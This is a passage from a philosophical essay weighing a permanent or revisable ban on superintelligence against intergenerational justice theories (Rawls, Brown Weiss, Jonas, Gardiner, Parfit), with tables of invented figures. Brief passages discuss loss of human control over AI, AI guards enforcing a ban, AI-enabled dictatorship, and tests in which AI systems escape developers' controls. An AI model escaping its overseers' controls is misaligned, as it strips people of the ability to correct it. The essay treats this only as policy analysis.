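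The definition also depends on what makes a future desirable. The forum essay points out that people's ethical views affect their concern about lost potential far more than their concern about extinction. Someone who hopes that trillions of happy digital minds will fill the galaxy may think a permanent ban almost as bad as extinction, while someone who wants her descendants to live good human lives on a healthy planet may think very little would be lost. A government would have to side with the first person to call the ban an existential catastrophe, but if it made the ban irrevocable, it would side with the second and prevent later people from ever reconsidering.

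### Would a ban last that long?

Finnveden and colleagues ask what it would take for an institution to pursue one goal for millions of years. The institution would have to preserve the goal without losing detail, keep pursuing it faithfully, and be strong enough to stop anyone from disrupting it. One of their examples of such a goal is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and a ban on superintelligence would work much the same way.

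People would find it hard to preserve the ban's goal, because writing records words better than intentions. Finnveden and colleagues observe that we can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. A judge in the year 3000 would have the same trouble with a ban from the 2020s. If somebody proposed to copy a gifted scientist's mind into a computer and run it a thousand times faster, the judge would have to guess whether the drafters would have called the result a superintelligence. A few such rulings could change the ban's meaning a great deal.

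Officials also have their own aims, and they die. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They contrast this with Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Death may therefore matter less than it seems, but only because so many rulers lose power in other ways first.

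Outsiders can also disrupt a ban. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took up firearms again, presumably because it feared a war with well-equipped foreigners. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would have no outsiders at first, but it would last only if every capable state stayed in it.

A ban that people enforced without AI would therefore probably erode, which weakens the objection that it is a form of lock-in. Critics cannot easily maintain both that the ban will collapse within a few centuries and that it will deprive humanity of its whole future. They can still argue that it would last long enough to do harm but too briefly to keep anyone safe.

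A ban may not erode, though. Finnveden and colleagues argue that human-level AI would make extremely durable institutions feasible, and they think weaker AI, or the right combination of other technologies, might be enough. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth if it was willing to give up economic growth and technological progress. New technologies have often changed people's values, as the printing press did by helping to spread Protestantism. A ban broad enough to slow science in general would therefore remove one of the forces most likely to end the ban.

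### AI as the enforcer

The surest way to make a ban last would be to have AI systems enforce it. Unlike human officials, they would not age or seek promotion. Finnveden and colleagues describe how the systems could store the ban's goal in many places and apply it to cases its writers never imagined. If one system's values seemed to have drifted, the institution could consult a fresh copy of it in its original state, or let many systems vote.

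All this needs only AI of roughly human ability, so a ban on systems that greatly exceed humans would allow it. Two stricter proposals would rule out the AI systems that could enforce a ban most reliably. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary covered systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

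Where such guards were legal, people would have to trust them completely. The guards would far outnumber any humans who might resist them, and their designers would have built them to disregard later generations who wanted to lift the ban. A population that could not overrule its AI guards would have lost control of AI, which is what most supporters of the ban want to prevent.

Engineers who knew how to keep a huge force of AI guards loyal for a million years would also have solved much of the problem that justified the ban. Some of it might remain, because a system far cleverer than people could be much harder to control than one of about human ability. But the engineers would have good reason to reconsider the ban before giving the guards the job of enforcing it.

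### What permanent enforcement would take

Without AI guards, people in every generation would have to enforce the ban themselves. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what it might take to contain a technology that could ruin civilization. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it.

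Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. His main illustration is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everyone wanted to live in peace, the few who did not would destroy cities. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

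A general defense against black balls would need much stronger global governance and what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost any dangerous act before it happens. In his most extreme example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behavior. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world income.

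Bostrom barely discusses the drawbacks of such powers in the paper, but he warns readers not to infer that the objections are weak. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks his proposal as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A reader replied that Bostrom thinks the case for surveillance is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely to be true, and that he would agree totalitarianism is an enormous risk.

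Enforcing a ban on superintelligence does not yet require anything like the panopticon, because developers need thousands of expensive chips even for today's best systems. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. If the trend continued, inspectors would have to lower that limit to one chip after about two and a half years to give the same protection. After ten years, the limit would be less than a thousandth of a chip, well below the power of an ordinary laptop.

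Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore restricts research that makes AI cheaper to build, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips, and would stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and authorities would track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Governments could also consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

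At first this might affect few people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and any of them might rediscover a forbidden method.

A government that banned superintelligence should find it easier to keep scientists' support than a government in Bostrom's imagined world would. It can explain why superintelligence is dangerous without explaining how to build one, whereas a government in Bostrom's world could not tell physicists why their field was closed without helping them work out how to make the bomb.

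The controls would have to last as long as the danger did. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability is permanent unless protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to do the harm. If nobody could ever control a superintelligence, the authorities would have to watch researchers forever. It is hard to think of a police power that governments have kept for centuries without misusing it.

### Could the enforcers become a regime?

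The powers needed to stop dangerous research could also help a government stay in office. It could classify an opponent's work as restricted, question her colleagues, and shut down the computers her party used. In an emergency, the Scher draft would let the head of its technical body immediately widen the boundaries of restricted research. The change could stand for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. The draft also allows for devices that would let the Council disable chips remotely. A government that wanted to keep such powers could always say the danger had not passed.

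Finnveden and colleagues argue that, in a world that already has human-level AI, leaders who set up central enforcement of international agreements just to survive their own lifetimes would have done most of the work of building a very stable order. They might then need little extra effort to make it last much longer. A system for enforcing a ban could become permanent in the same way, without anyone planning it at the start, because each government could add a little more stability to what it inherited.

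Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but argue that the present course carries far more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. The agreement would prevent this and give governments time to build the institutions they need. Scher and colleagues would reduce the remaining risk by limiting officials' authority, sharing control among countries and making the process transparent. The website for If Anyone Builds It adds that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

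The reply is convincing if the alternative is an unregulated race. It is less convincing as a defense of a permanent ban, because it relies on the agreement being temporary. Time to build better institutions is valuable because people will eventually use them to decide about superintelligence. An irrevocable ban would prevent people from ever making that decision, while the danger from the enforcers would continue.

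### Building early as the greater lock-in

Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence itself risks lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues mainly describe the lock-in that AI would make possible. A ruler with loyal AI systems would no longer need soldiers who might refuse to fire or officials who might join a coup, and he could watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues also count human extinction as lock-in, so a mistaken launch of superintelligence could fix the future far more completely than any law.

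Building early would also leave people little time to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They compare this to living through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People might have to make decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as who can own resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect well-behaved superintelligence to help with some of these problems, but think people must work on others, such as agreements to share power, before it arrives.

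This is a strong argument against building superintelligence soon, but it does not show that lock-in would follow. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in would be feasible, and people could use the same technology to protect elections and basic rights. A ban on superintelligence alone would not remove the danger either, because human-level AI would be enough to sustain a permanent dictatorship. A country that feared lock-in would also need rules about who could command large numbers of less capable systems.

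### A long reflection

*The Precipice* offers an alternative to building superintelligence early or banning it forever. Ord proposes that humanity first secure itself against existential catastrophe and then hold a "long reflection", an extended period for considering what to do with the future before taking irreversible steps. A ban on superintelligence could provide part of that security, as long as people could lift it once they had decided.

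One problem with the proposal is that nobody has a procedure for deciding when humanity has finished reflecting, and those who benefited from the delay could always ask for more time. The reflection would also go badly if the ban's research controls kept people from studying superintelligence.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could protect its values by suppressing any reasoning that might change them, which in the extreme would end progress in philosophy. A government could similarly protect a ban on superintelligence by treating arguments for repeal as a threat to safety. People's continued support for the ban would then be very weak evidence of what they would have concluded in a free debate.

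Some stability can still help people deliberate. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A ban designed this way could withstand bribery, panic and foreign threats, but a well-informed public could still end it.

### Locking in a value and locking out a technology

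Supporters can also say that banning one technology is much milder than locking in a whole set of values. A state that imposed a single religion forever would govern how people married, taught their children and treated unbelievers. Under a ban on superintelligence, people could still change their religion, their economy and most of their laws. Few of us would object to a permanent ban on nerve gas on the ground that it locked in the values of the 1990s.

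Unlike nerve gas, which has hardly any good uses, a safe superintelligence might be useful for almost everything. Banning it could limit what people achieve in medicine, science and space, whatever their values. Finnveden and colleagues apply the term lock-in to any important feature of the long-term future, so a ban could qualify even if people's values kept changing freely.

The ban also depends on a value judgment that safety and human control matter more than what superintelligence might bring. As long as extinction is a serious possibility, people with very different values can agree on this, since extinction would defeat almost all of their aims. If people learned to build superintelligence safely, those who still wanted a ban would need a more specific reason, such as a belief that humans ought to make their own discoveries. An irrevocable ban would then impose that belief on everyone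 who rejected it, which would be much closer to locking in a value.

How much else a permanent ban would lock in would depend on how people enforced it. Citizens could govern themselves much as they do now if inspectors only had to visit a few chip factories, but if everyone had to wear a camera, the ban would also lock in a form of government.

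## What the present generation owes its successors

People in 2126 will inherit a danger if we build superintelligence and lose control of it, or go without a benefit if we ban it and it could have been safe. They can't bargain with us over either choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power, in which the living can set back the interests of remote generations, who can do nothing to the living in return.

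Philosophers and lawyers have asked what fairness requires under these conditions, mostly with savings, pollution and climate change in mind. Their theories can also be used to assess building superintelligence now, adopting a revisable ban or adopting an irrevocable one.

### Rawls and just savings

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of what a generation owes its successors. He asks what principles people would choose if they knew that they all belonged to the same generation but not which one. They must decide how much each generation should save for the next, and savings can include schools and knowledge as well as money.

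The people choosing principles in Rawls's original position cannot change what earlier generations did, so if they are selfish, they might agree to save nothing. Rawls at first assumed that they would care about their descendants. He later replaced this assumption with a rule that they must choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Critics object that this ignores the first generation, which has to save although nobody saved for it. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024) tries to answer this objection.

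Under Rawls's just savings principle, each generation must save toward just institutions until they are secure. After that, it need only do what keeps them going, though Rawls adds that it should leave at least the equivalent of what it received. Brandstedt (2021), in *The Just Savings Principle*, contrasts this aim with the utilitarian theory of optimal growth. A utilitarian might say that we owe our successors superintelligence if it would make them much better off, whereas Rawls's principle requires us to leave them working courts, schools and elections, and the means to maintain them. Some countries already have reasonably just institutions without superintelligence, so a ban would not normally deprive anyone of what his principle requires.

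Supporters of building superintelligence could reply that much of the world is still in the first stage, and that superintelligence might produce the wealth to move those places to the second. It might, but many unjust governments already have plenty of wealth and technology, and a dictator could use superintelligence to stay in power.

Building superintelligence now fails Rawls's test as long as there is a serious chance that it would end self-government. Rawls's principle concerns how much each generation should save for later ones, but we can apply the same test to the risks it imposes on them. People who didn't know whether they would live before or after the launch would hardly want an earlier generation to have risked their self-government on it.

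The same question counts against an irrevocable ban. We can be glad that biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, and also that they were able to resume them, because manufacturers now use those methods to make insulin. The biologists did not know how their research would turn out, but if it had looked more dangerous, they could have continued the pause.

Brandstedt points out that Rawls also wants generations to share the burdens of saving fairly. Under a revisable ban, the early generations resemble savers, because they go without superintelligence and pay for safety research, and a later generation may benefit. An irrevocable ban makes every generation go without, so none can benefit. If superintelligence could be made safe, their sacrifice would continue after it had stopped serving any purpose.

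We did not inherit superintelligence, so not passing it on does not leave our successors with less than we inherited. We would leave them with less if we enforced the ban by destroying chip factories and scientific knowledge.

### Would people have enough?

According to sufficiency theories, justice requires above all that everyone has enough. People below that threshold have a priority claim to help, while the claims of people above it become weaker or disappear. In the strongest version, no gain to people who already have enough can justify leaving someone below the threshold.

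Whether everyone could have enough without superintelligence depends on what counts as enough. If it means meeting basic needs such as food, shelter and ordinary medical care, a world without superintelligence could provide it for everyone. Most of what the poorest people lack today, including clean water and common medicines, already exists.

But the threshold may rise. In 1800 nobody thought a person needed anesthesia to have enough, because there wasn't any. Today we would say that someone who has to have surgery without it is far below the threshold. If a safe superintelligence could cure dementia, people who knew this might regard old age with dementia the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account allows for part of this change, because on that account basic needs are the same in every period but the means of satisfying them vary with social and economic conditions.

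It therefore matters who sets the level. Legislators in the 2020s who pass an irrevocable ban are deciding that life without superintelligence will be good enough for everyone who ever lives. Under a revisable ban, people in 2126 can judge this by their own standards. Setting the level at the average of what people have at the time would not solve the problem, because then a ban would never count as leaving people with too little as long as everyone went without equally.

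The "headcount" version of sufficiency theory, which says to maximize the number of people who have enough, can favor building superintelligence now, even though doing so risks everything people need for gains that many of them don't need. Suppose that 8 billion of 10 billion people have enough, and that launching superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of providing enough for everyone and a 10 percent chance of leaving nobody with enough. On average, 9 billion people would have enough after a launch and 8 billion under a permanent ban. With these invented population figures, the principle favors launching whenever the risk is below 20 percent, the share of people who lack enough.

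The calculation assumes that whoever owned the superintelligence would share its benefits, and that the other 2 billion people could not get help any other way. Both assumptions are doubtful. Waiting could also be better by the principle's own standard. If research during a revisable ban cut the risk to 1 percent, the expected number of people with enough in a later generation of the same size would be 9.9 billion.

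Sufficiency theories also have a gap about extinction. People who never exist don't lack anything, and most philosophers deny that possible people have a right to be born. Under a theory based only on the rights of future people, launching superintelligence can be wrong because it kills the living or leaves survivors in misery. But the theory may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to one with no people.

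Some philosophers fill this gap by looking at what extinction would mean to people alive before it. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects would lose their point if nobody came after us. A researcher, for example, may work for decades on a disease she doesn't expect anyone to cure in her lifetime. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a means of extinction undermines people's security even if extinction never happens. Both arguments count against a reckless launch, but neither requires a ban to continue after the danger has gone.

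### Brown Weiss and the duty to conserve options

Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, compares each generation to a trustee who may use the planet but must look after it for those who come next. In her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, she set out three duties to later generations. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law* (Brown Weiss, 2008) summarizes them as conserving options, quality and access.

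Conserving options means maintaining the diversity of natural and cultural resources so that later generations can solve their own problems and satisfy their own values. Brown Weiss stresses that we cannot predict those values. Conserving quality means leaving the planet, on balance, no worse than we found it. Conserving access means giving every generation fair use of what it inherits.

A ban on superintelligence would take one option away from later generations, whereas extinction or loss of control could take away nearly all of them. Building it now therefore fails the test of keeping successors' options open, unless the builders can show that people would stay in control.

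A ban does not clearly violate the duty to preserve later generations' options. Nobody has built superintelligence, so it is not part of the inherited resource base, and the duty does not require us to maximize diversity. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) describes the duty as not to "unduly restrict" the options of later generations, which allows a restriction with a good enough reason.

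Brown Weiss, in *Sharing Water Resources with Future Generations*, counts technology, such as desalination, among the options worth conserving. She also treats research as part of what we owe later generations, especially where companies would not pay for it. A country that had used up an underground water source might have a duty to look for alternatives. By the same reasoning, a generation that bans superintelligence should fund research into making it safe and into other ways of getting its benefits.

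Her duty of access bears on how governments enforce a ban. She thinks later people should not have to pay an extraordinarily high price for an essential resource because of how we used it. If we dismantled the chip factories, later people might have to pay such a price to rebuild them before they could make any use of a repeal.

Brown Weiss rejects the extremes of preserving the planet exactly as it is and consuming freely in the hope that this will make later generations richer. An irrevocable ban resembles the first, although it would freeze only one technology, and building superintelligence now resembles the second. She also holds that fairness must not require the living to sacrifice greatly for later generations. If Bostrom is anywhere near right about the lives superintelligence could save, a ban of many decades would require a very large sacrifice.

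### Jonas and the wager on humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas believed that humanity has a duty to go on existing. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbor, concerned people who were alive at the same time. A person's actions had few far-reaching effects, so she didn't need to predict much. The effects of modern technology are vast, cumulative and often irreversible, and our power to act has outgrown our ability to foresee the results. He concluded that we have a duty to learn as much as we can about those results, and to restrain ourselves where we remain ignorant.

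In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas turns this restraint into a rule about risk. We can't avoid taking chances with other people's interests in ordinary life, but we may never stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). Because we can't calculate the remote effects of new technology, he also recommends a "heuristics of fear", which means giving gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones.

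Jonas holds that humanity has a duty to continue existing, but he doesn't base it on a right of unborn people to be born. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) presents this duty as the foundation under Kant's ethics, since Kant assumed that there would be people to follow moral rules. Jonas bases the duty on nature. Living things strive to stay alive, which he takes as evidence that existence is better than nonexistence. Only human beings can take responsibility for protecting life, he argues, so they must make sure that someone remains to do it. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, considers this the weak part of the theory because it needs a rational metaphysics that Jonas never establishes. But many people who reject the metaphysics would still accept the duty.

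Jonas's rule forbids building superintelligence now if there is any realistic chance of extinction, however large the possible gains. It also supports an irrevocable ban more strongly than the other theories do. Jonas holds that we should consult an "ought" that "stands above both of us" rather than our successors' wishes. On this view, if it is wrong to gamble with humanity now, it will still be wrong in 2126, even if everyone alive then votes for it.

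Jonas might object even to a safe superintelligence. He criticized the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch's hope that machines would do all the drudgery until work and hobbies became the same thing. Jonas thought people in such a world would lose their dignity because they would know that nothing they did really mattered. If he is right, safe superintelligence could threaten humanity's essence without threatening its existence. This is one of the few arguments for a permanent ban that would still apply if safety research succeeded. But it depends on a contested ideal. Many retired people find dignity in gardening and grandchildren, and a permanent ban based on Jonas's ideal would prevent anyone from finding out whether he was right.

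The main objection to his rule is that a civilization without superintelligence also runs risks, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, which superintelligence might help prevent. If every option stakes humanity's existence, a rule against ever staking it gives us no way to choose.

Jonas has a partial reply. He was mainly attacking people who would gamble to improve a human condition that was already bearable. Someone who wants superintelligence in order to prevent extinction is not making that gamble, but she must still show that going without it is more dangerous than building it, which she can do only by comparing probabilities.

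Suppose that, without superintelligence, humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5 percent over a century. Suppose also that launching superintelligence now has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction but otherwise removes all later risk, and that waiting 20 years for safety research cuts that chance to 1 percent. The total risk of waiting and then launching is about 3 percent, roughly 2 from the wait and 1 from the launch. On these invented figures, a revisable ban followed by a launch is the safest choice, and an irrevocable ban is the most dangerous.

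The ranking changes if the yearly risk is only 0.01 percent. A century under the ban carries a risk of about 1 percent, slightly less than the 1.2 percent from waiting and launching, but the ban's risk grows to about 3 percent after three centuries. If superintelligence could never become safer than it is now, the ban would remain the safer choice for about five centuries. A person who cared only about humanity's survival could therefore support any of the bans, depending on estimates that nobody can make with confidence.

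The heuristics of fear doesn't settle the matter, because there are gloomy forecasts both with and without a ban. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also reports critics' objection that anyone who always discounts good news will end up with distorted beliefs. One answer is that researchers should weigh the evidence on superintelligence evenly, while regulators can act on a warning before anyone has proved it. This works only if the regulators let the research continue.

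### Gardiner and the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited rule in 2006. It is based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Maximin is too cautious for everyday use. Under it, we would choose an option that yields either 7 or 6 over one that yields either 15 or 5. Gardiner therefore applies maximin only when four conditions hold, using criteria he takes from Rawls.

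1. We cannot reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes we consider are realistic.

Superintelligence probably meets the first condition today, because it has no track record and informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous it would be. But it would no longer meet the condition if decades of testing gave people good estimates of the danger. Supporters of a ban could then turn to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), which argues that precaution rests better on the idea that bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when we know their probabilities. This view still gives other outcomes some weight, though, so a small enough danger could eventually be worth accepting.

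The third condition clearly holds, because extinction is unacceptable. The fourth is more controversial, since no superintelligence exists. Tests in which AI systems escape their developers' controls make loss of control a credible threat, although they don't show that it is likely. The same standard must apply to the dangers of a ban. If a civilization without superintelligence could also realistically destroy itself, extinction is the worst outcome of both options, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

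People who want to build superintelligence reject the second condition. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A healthy legislator with a comfortable life may well feel that way about superintelligence, but a mother whose child has an incurable disease may not. She could reasonably deny that a cure is a small gain above an acceptable minimum. We don't know how people in 2126 will feel, so nobody can claim now that they will meet this condition.

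An alternative rule, minimax regret, gives forgone benefits more weight. An outcome's regret is how far it falls short of the best we could have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table uses the invented values from the earlier comparison of building and banning.

| Choice | If superintelligence is safe | If it is catastrophic | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
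|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Revisable ban, and successors judge correctly | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Revisable ban, and successors judge wrongly | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Irrevocable ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If successors judge correctly, maximin ranks the revisable and irrevocable bans equally, and minimax regret favors the revisable one. If successors might lift the ban while superintelligence would still be catastrophic, both rules favor the irrevocable one. This gives supporters of permanence a real argument, but they must assume that successors could make a disastrous mistake even with better evidence than ours, that the ban itself carries no comparable danger, and, if they rely on Gardiner's rule, that the forgone gains matter little.

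Gardiner thinks his principle matches our intuitions about clear cases of precaution, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues instead that a few different practices from navigation match them better. Even the insurance example gives little support to an irrevocable ban, because people renew home insurance every year and stop when they no longer own the house.

### What the answers depend on

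A revisable ban is compatible with all of these theories as long as the chance of catastrophe is substantial, research could reduce it, and that research continues. Only the headcount principle gives much support to building now, and even under that principle waiting is usually better. The theories differ mainly in the conditions under which a ban could be permanent or building would become acceptable.

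| Theory | A permanent ban is acceptable if | Building is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Just savings | Just institutions can last without superintelligence, and it can never be made safe | Just institutions would remain secure |
| Sufficiency | People would have enough without it, by standards they could accept | It would not push people below the threshold |
| Conserving options | It would always destroy more options than it created | People would keep control of it |
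| Jonas's rule | Humanity is safer without it, or could not live a genuinely human life with it | Going without it is the greater threat to survival |
| Gardiner's conditions | Successors might lift a revisable ban too soon, and the forgone gains matter little | People can estimate the danger well and find it small |

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If Fry is right that nobody could ever control a superintelligence, all five theories could permit a permanent ban, as long as civilization can survive without superintelligence. If Bengio is right that research might make control possible, most of them would support letting later people lift the ban. Estimates of the other dangers humanity faces matter most for Jonas's rule, and the reliability of later governments matters most for Gardiner's.

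How much the forgone gains matter depends partly on what people value, so evidence alone cannot settle it. The people who live under the ban will have the strongest claim to decide, since they will be the ones who forgo those gains.

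## Whether people born under a ban could be wronged by it

A ban on superintelligence that lasts for generations affects which people are born. Most of those alive in 2126 would never have existed without it, so it is hard to see how the ban could have made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, even though they go without whatever a safe superintelligence could have given them.

### Parfit's depletion case

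In *The Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) starts from the fact that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have been somebody else, and you would never have existed.

Parfit then imagines a community that must choose whether to use up or conserve certain resources. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice also affects the details of everyone's life, including whom people marry and when they have children. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, no one living in the community would have been born if it had chosen the other policy. He asks how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

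Suppose the community chooses depletion. The people who live later have harder lives, but their lives are worth living, and other people would have existed in their place under conservation. Depletion is therefore not worse for any of them. Parfit and most people who consider the case still think there is a strong moral reason against depletion. The non-identity problem is the problem of explaining that reason.

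### The argument applied to a ban

If the United States bans superintelligence in 2027, some engineers who would have moved to San Francisco will stay in Ohio and marry someone there. Couples who lost money on AI shares may wait a year before having a child. Their children will meet other people and have children of their own, so the ban will change who is born in more and more families. Much smaller policies have changed who exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange program may have led to more than a million births.

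*Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* argues that how many people owe their existence to a climate policy depends on what we compare the policy with. The same applies to a ban on superintelligence. Building superintelligence could change how everyone works and how long they live, so the choice between building and banning it might lead to entirely different populations within a few generations. An irrevocable ban and a revisable one would affect daily life in much the same way at first, so some of the same people might be born under both. They could complain if a clause against repeal kept voters from lifting the ban in time to help them. But even a small change in when a couple conceives produces a different child, so few people born in 2100 could make this complaint.

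Someone born in 2100 whose life is worth living can't say that the ban deprived her of a better life, because without the ban somebody else would have had that life.

### Builders and people already alive

The same reasoning can be used to defend people who build superintelligence. Suppose a company launches a superintelligence in 2030 and keeps control of it, and that by 2126 everyone else is comfortable but powerless. Those people would owe their existence to the launch, so it would not have made them worse off either. If the launch killed everyone, there would be no later people to make worse off. The difficulty therefore applies both to campaigners who say that a launch would rob our great-grandchildren and to opponents who say that a ban would.

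The argument doesn't excuse a policy that gives people lives not worth living. It also doesn't apply to anyone who would exist whatever we chose. A child who is five when a ban passes in 2027 already exists. If she dies at 60 of a disease that a safe superintelligence would have cured, the ban has made her worse off in the ordinary sense. Everyone over 33 in 2060 will also have been alive when the ban passed, so it could make them worse off in the same way.

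### Three policies compared

Suppose, using invented figures, that 8 billion people are alive now and that three policies would each lead to entirely different people being born later. Welfare runs up to 100. A life below 0 is not worth living, and a person has enough at 50. Extinction, if it happens, comes soon, leaves everyone now alive with a welfare of 20, and prevents any later births. Building superintelligence now greatly benefits present people but leaves later people with little control over their lives.

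| Policy | Chance of extinction | People now alive, if humanity survives | Later people, if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20% | 8 billion at 90 | 20 billion at 40 |
| Revisable ban, lifted when building is safe enough | 10% | 8 billion at 80 | 10 billion at 90 |
| Irrevocable ban | 10% | 8 billion at 70 | 10 billion at 60 |

On a narrow person-affecting view, like the one in Bostrom's models, the ranking of policies depends only on people now alive, because in this example nobody born later would exist under more than one policy. If we build superintelligence now, the average welfare of people now alive is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20, or 76.

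On the total view, we add up everyone's welfare. Building now gives the present 8 billion people 8 × 76 = 608 and later people 0.8 × 20 × 40 = 640, for a total of 1,248.

On a threshold view, we count the people who have less than enough. If we build now, there is an 80 percent chance that 20 billion later people will be below the threshold of 50 and a 20 percent chance that 8 billion present people will be. The expected number of people below the threshold is therefore 17.6 billion.

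| Policy | Narrow view: average welfare of people now alive | Total view: welfare in billions | Threshold view: average number below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 76 (best) | 1,248 | 17.6 billion (worst) |
| Revisable ban | 74 | 1,402 (best) | 0.8 billion (joint best) |
| Irrevocable ban | 65 (worst) | 1,060 (worst) | 0.8 billion (joint best) |

Under the narrow view, building superintelligence now is the best policy as long as its risk of causing human extinction is below about 23 percent. The view gives no extra weight to the end of human history. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that everybody chooses to live for a thousand years in a way that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. Many people would think something of great value had been lost, but on the narrow view nobody has lost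 anything.

On the total view, extinction is much worse, and building now is best only if the risk is below about 9 percent. But this view can favor a large population over a well-off one. If building now led to 30 billion later people instead of 20 billion, its total would rise to 1,568 and it would rank first, even though each of those people had less than enough. In the extreme version, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes.

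The two bans tie on the threshold view because people at 60 have enough, and missing the chance to reach 90 does not count. With a threshold of 65, the irrevocable ban would leave an average of 9.8 billion people below it, so the verdict on a permanent ban depends heavily on where we set the threshold.

### Bad, but not for anyone in particular

Parfit concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. By this principle, the irrevocable ban in the example is worse than the revisable one, because 10 billion people live at a welfare level of 60 when 10 billion others could have lived at 90.

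Parfit defends this with a choice between two medical programs. One would treat women during pregnancy to cure 1,000 children a year of a handicap. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that each year 1,000 children would be born without the handicap instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit thinks the programs are equally worthwhile, even though only the first makes any particular child better off. Otsuka, who denied that dead generations have authority over us, disagrees, arguing that it matters morally whether someone is worse off than she could have been. If he is right, a loss to someone alive today counts for more than an equal shortfall in the life of someone born under the ban.

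Parfit's principle doesn't cover cases where the number of people differs, as it would between building superintelligence and banning it. The total view covers them but leads to the repugnant conclusion. On the average view, it could be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were even happier. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a compromise in which a life adds value only if its well-being is above some critical level. Strangely, this means a world of lives slightly below that level, all worth living, can be worse than a world of lives not worth living.

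Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, point out that theories based on the value of outcomes can often explain why an act was wrong but struggle to explain how it wronged its apparent victims. Even a perfect impersonal principle would have this problem. It matters for legitimacy because lawmakers who passed an irrevocable ban might have made the world worse than it could have been, yet owe no justification to someone born in 2100.

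### Harm as falling below a threshold

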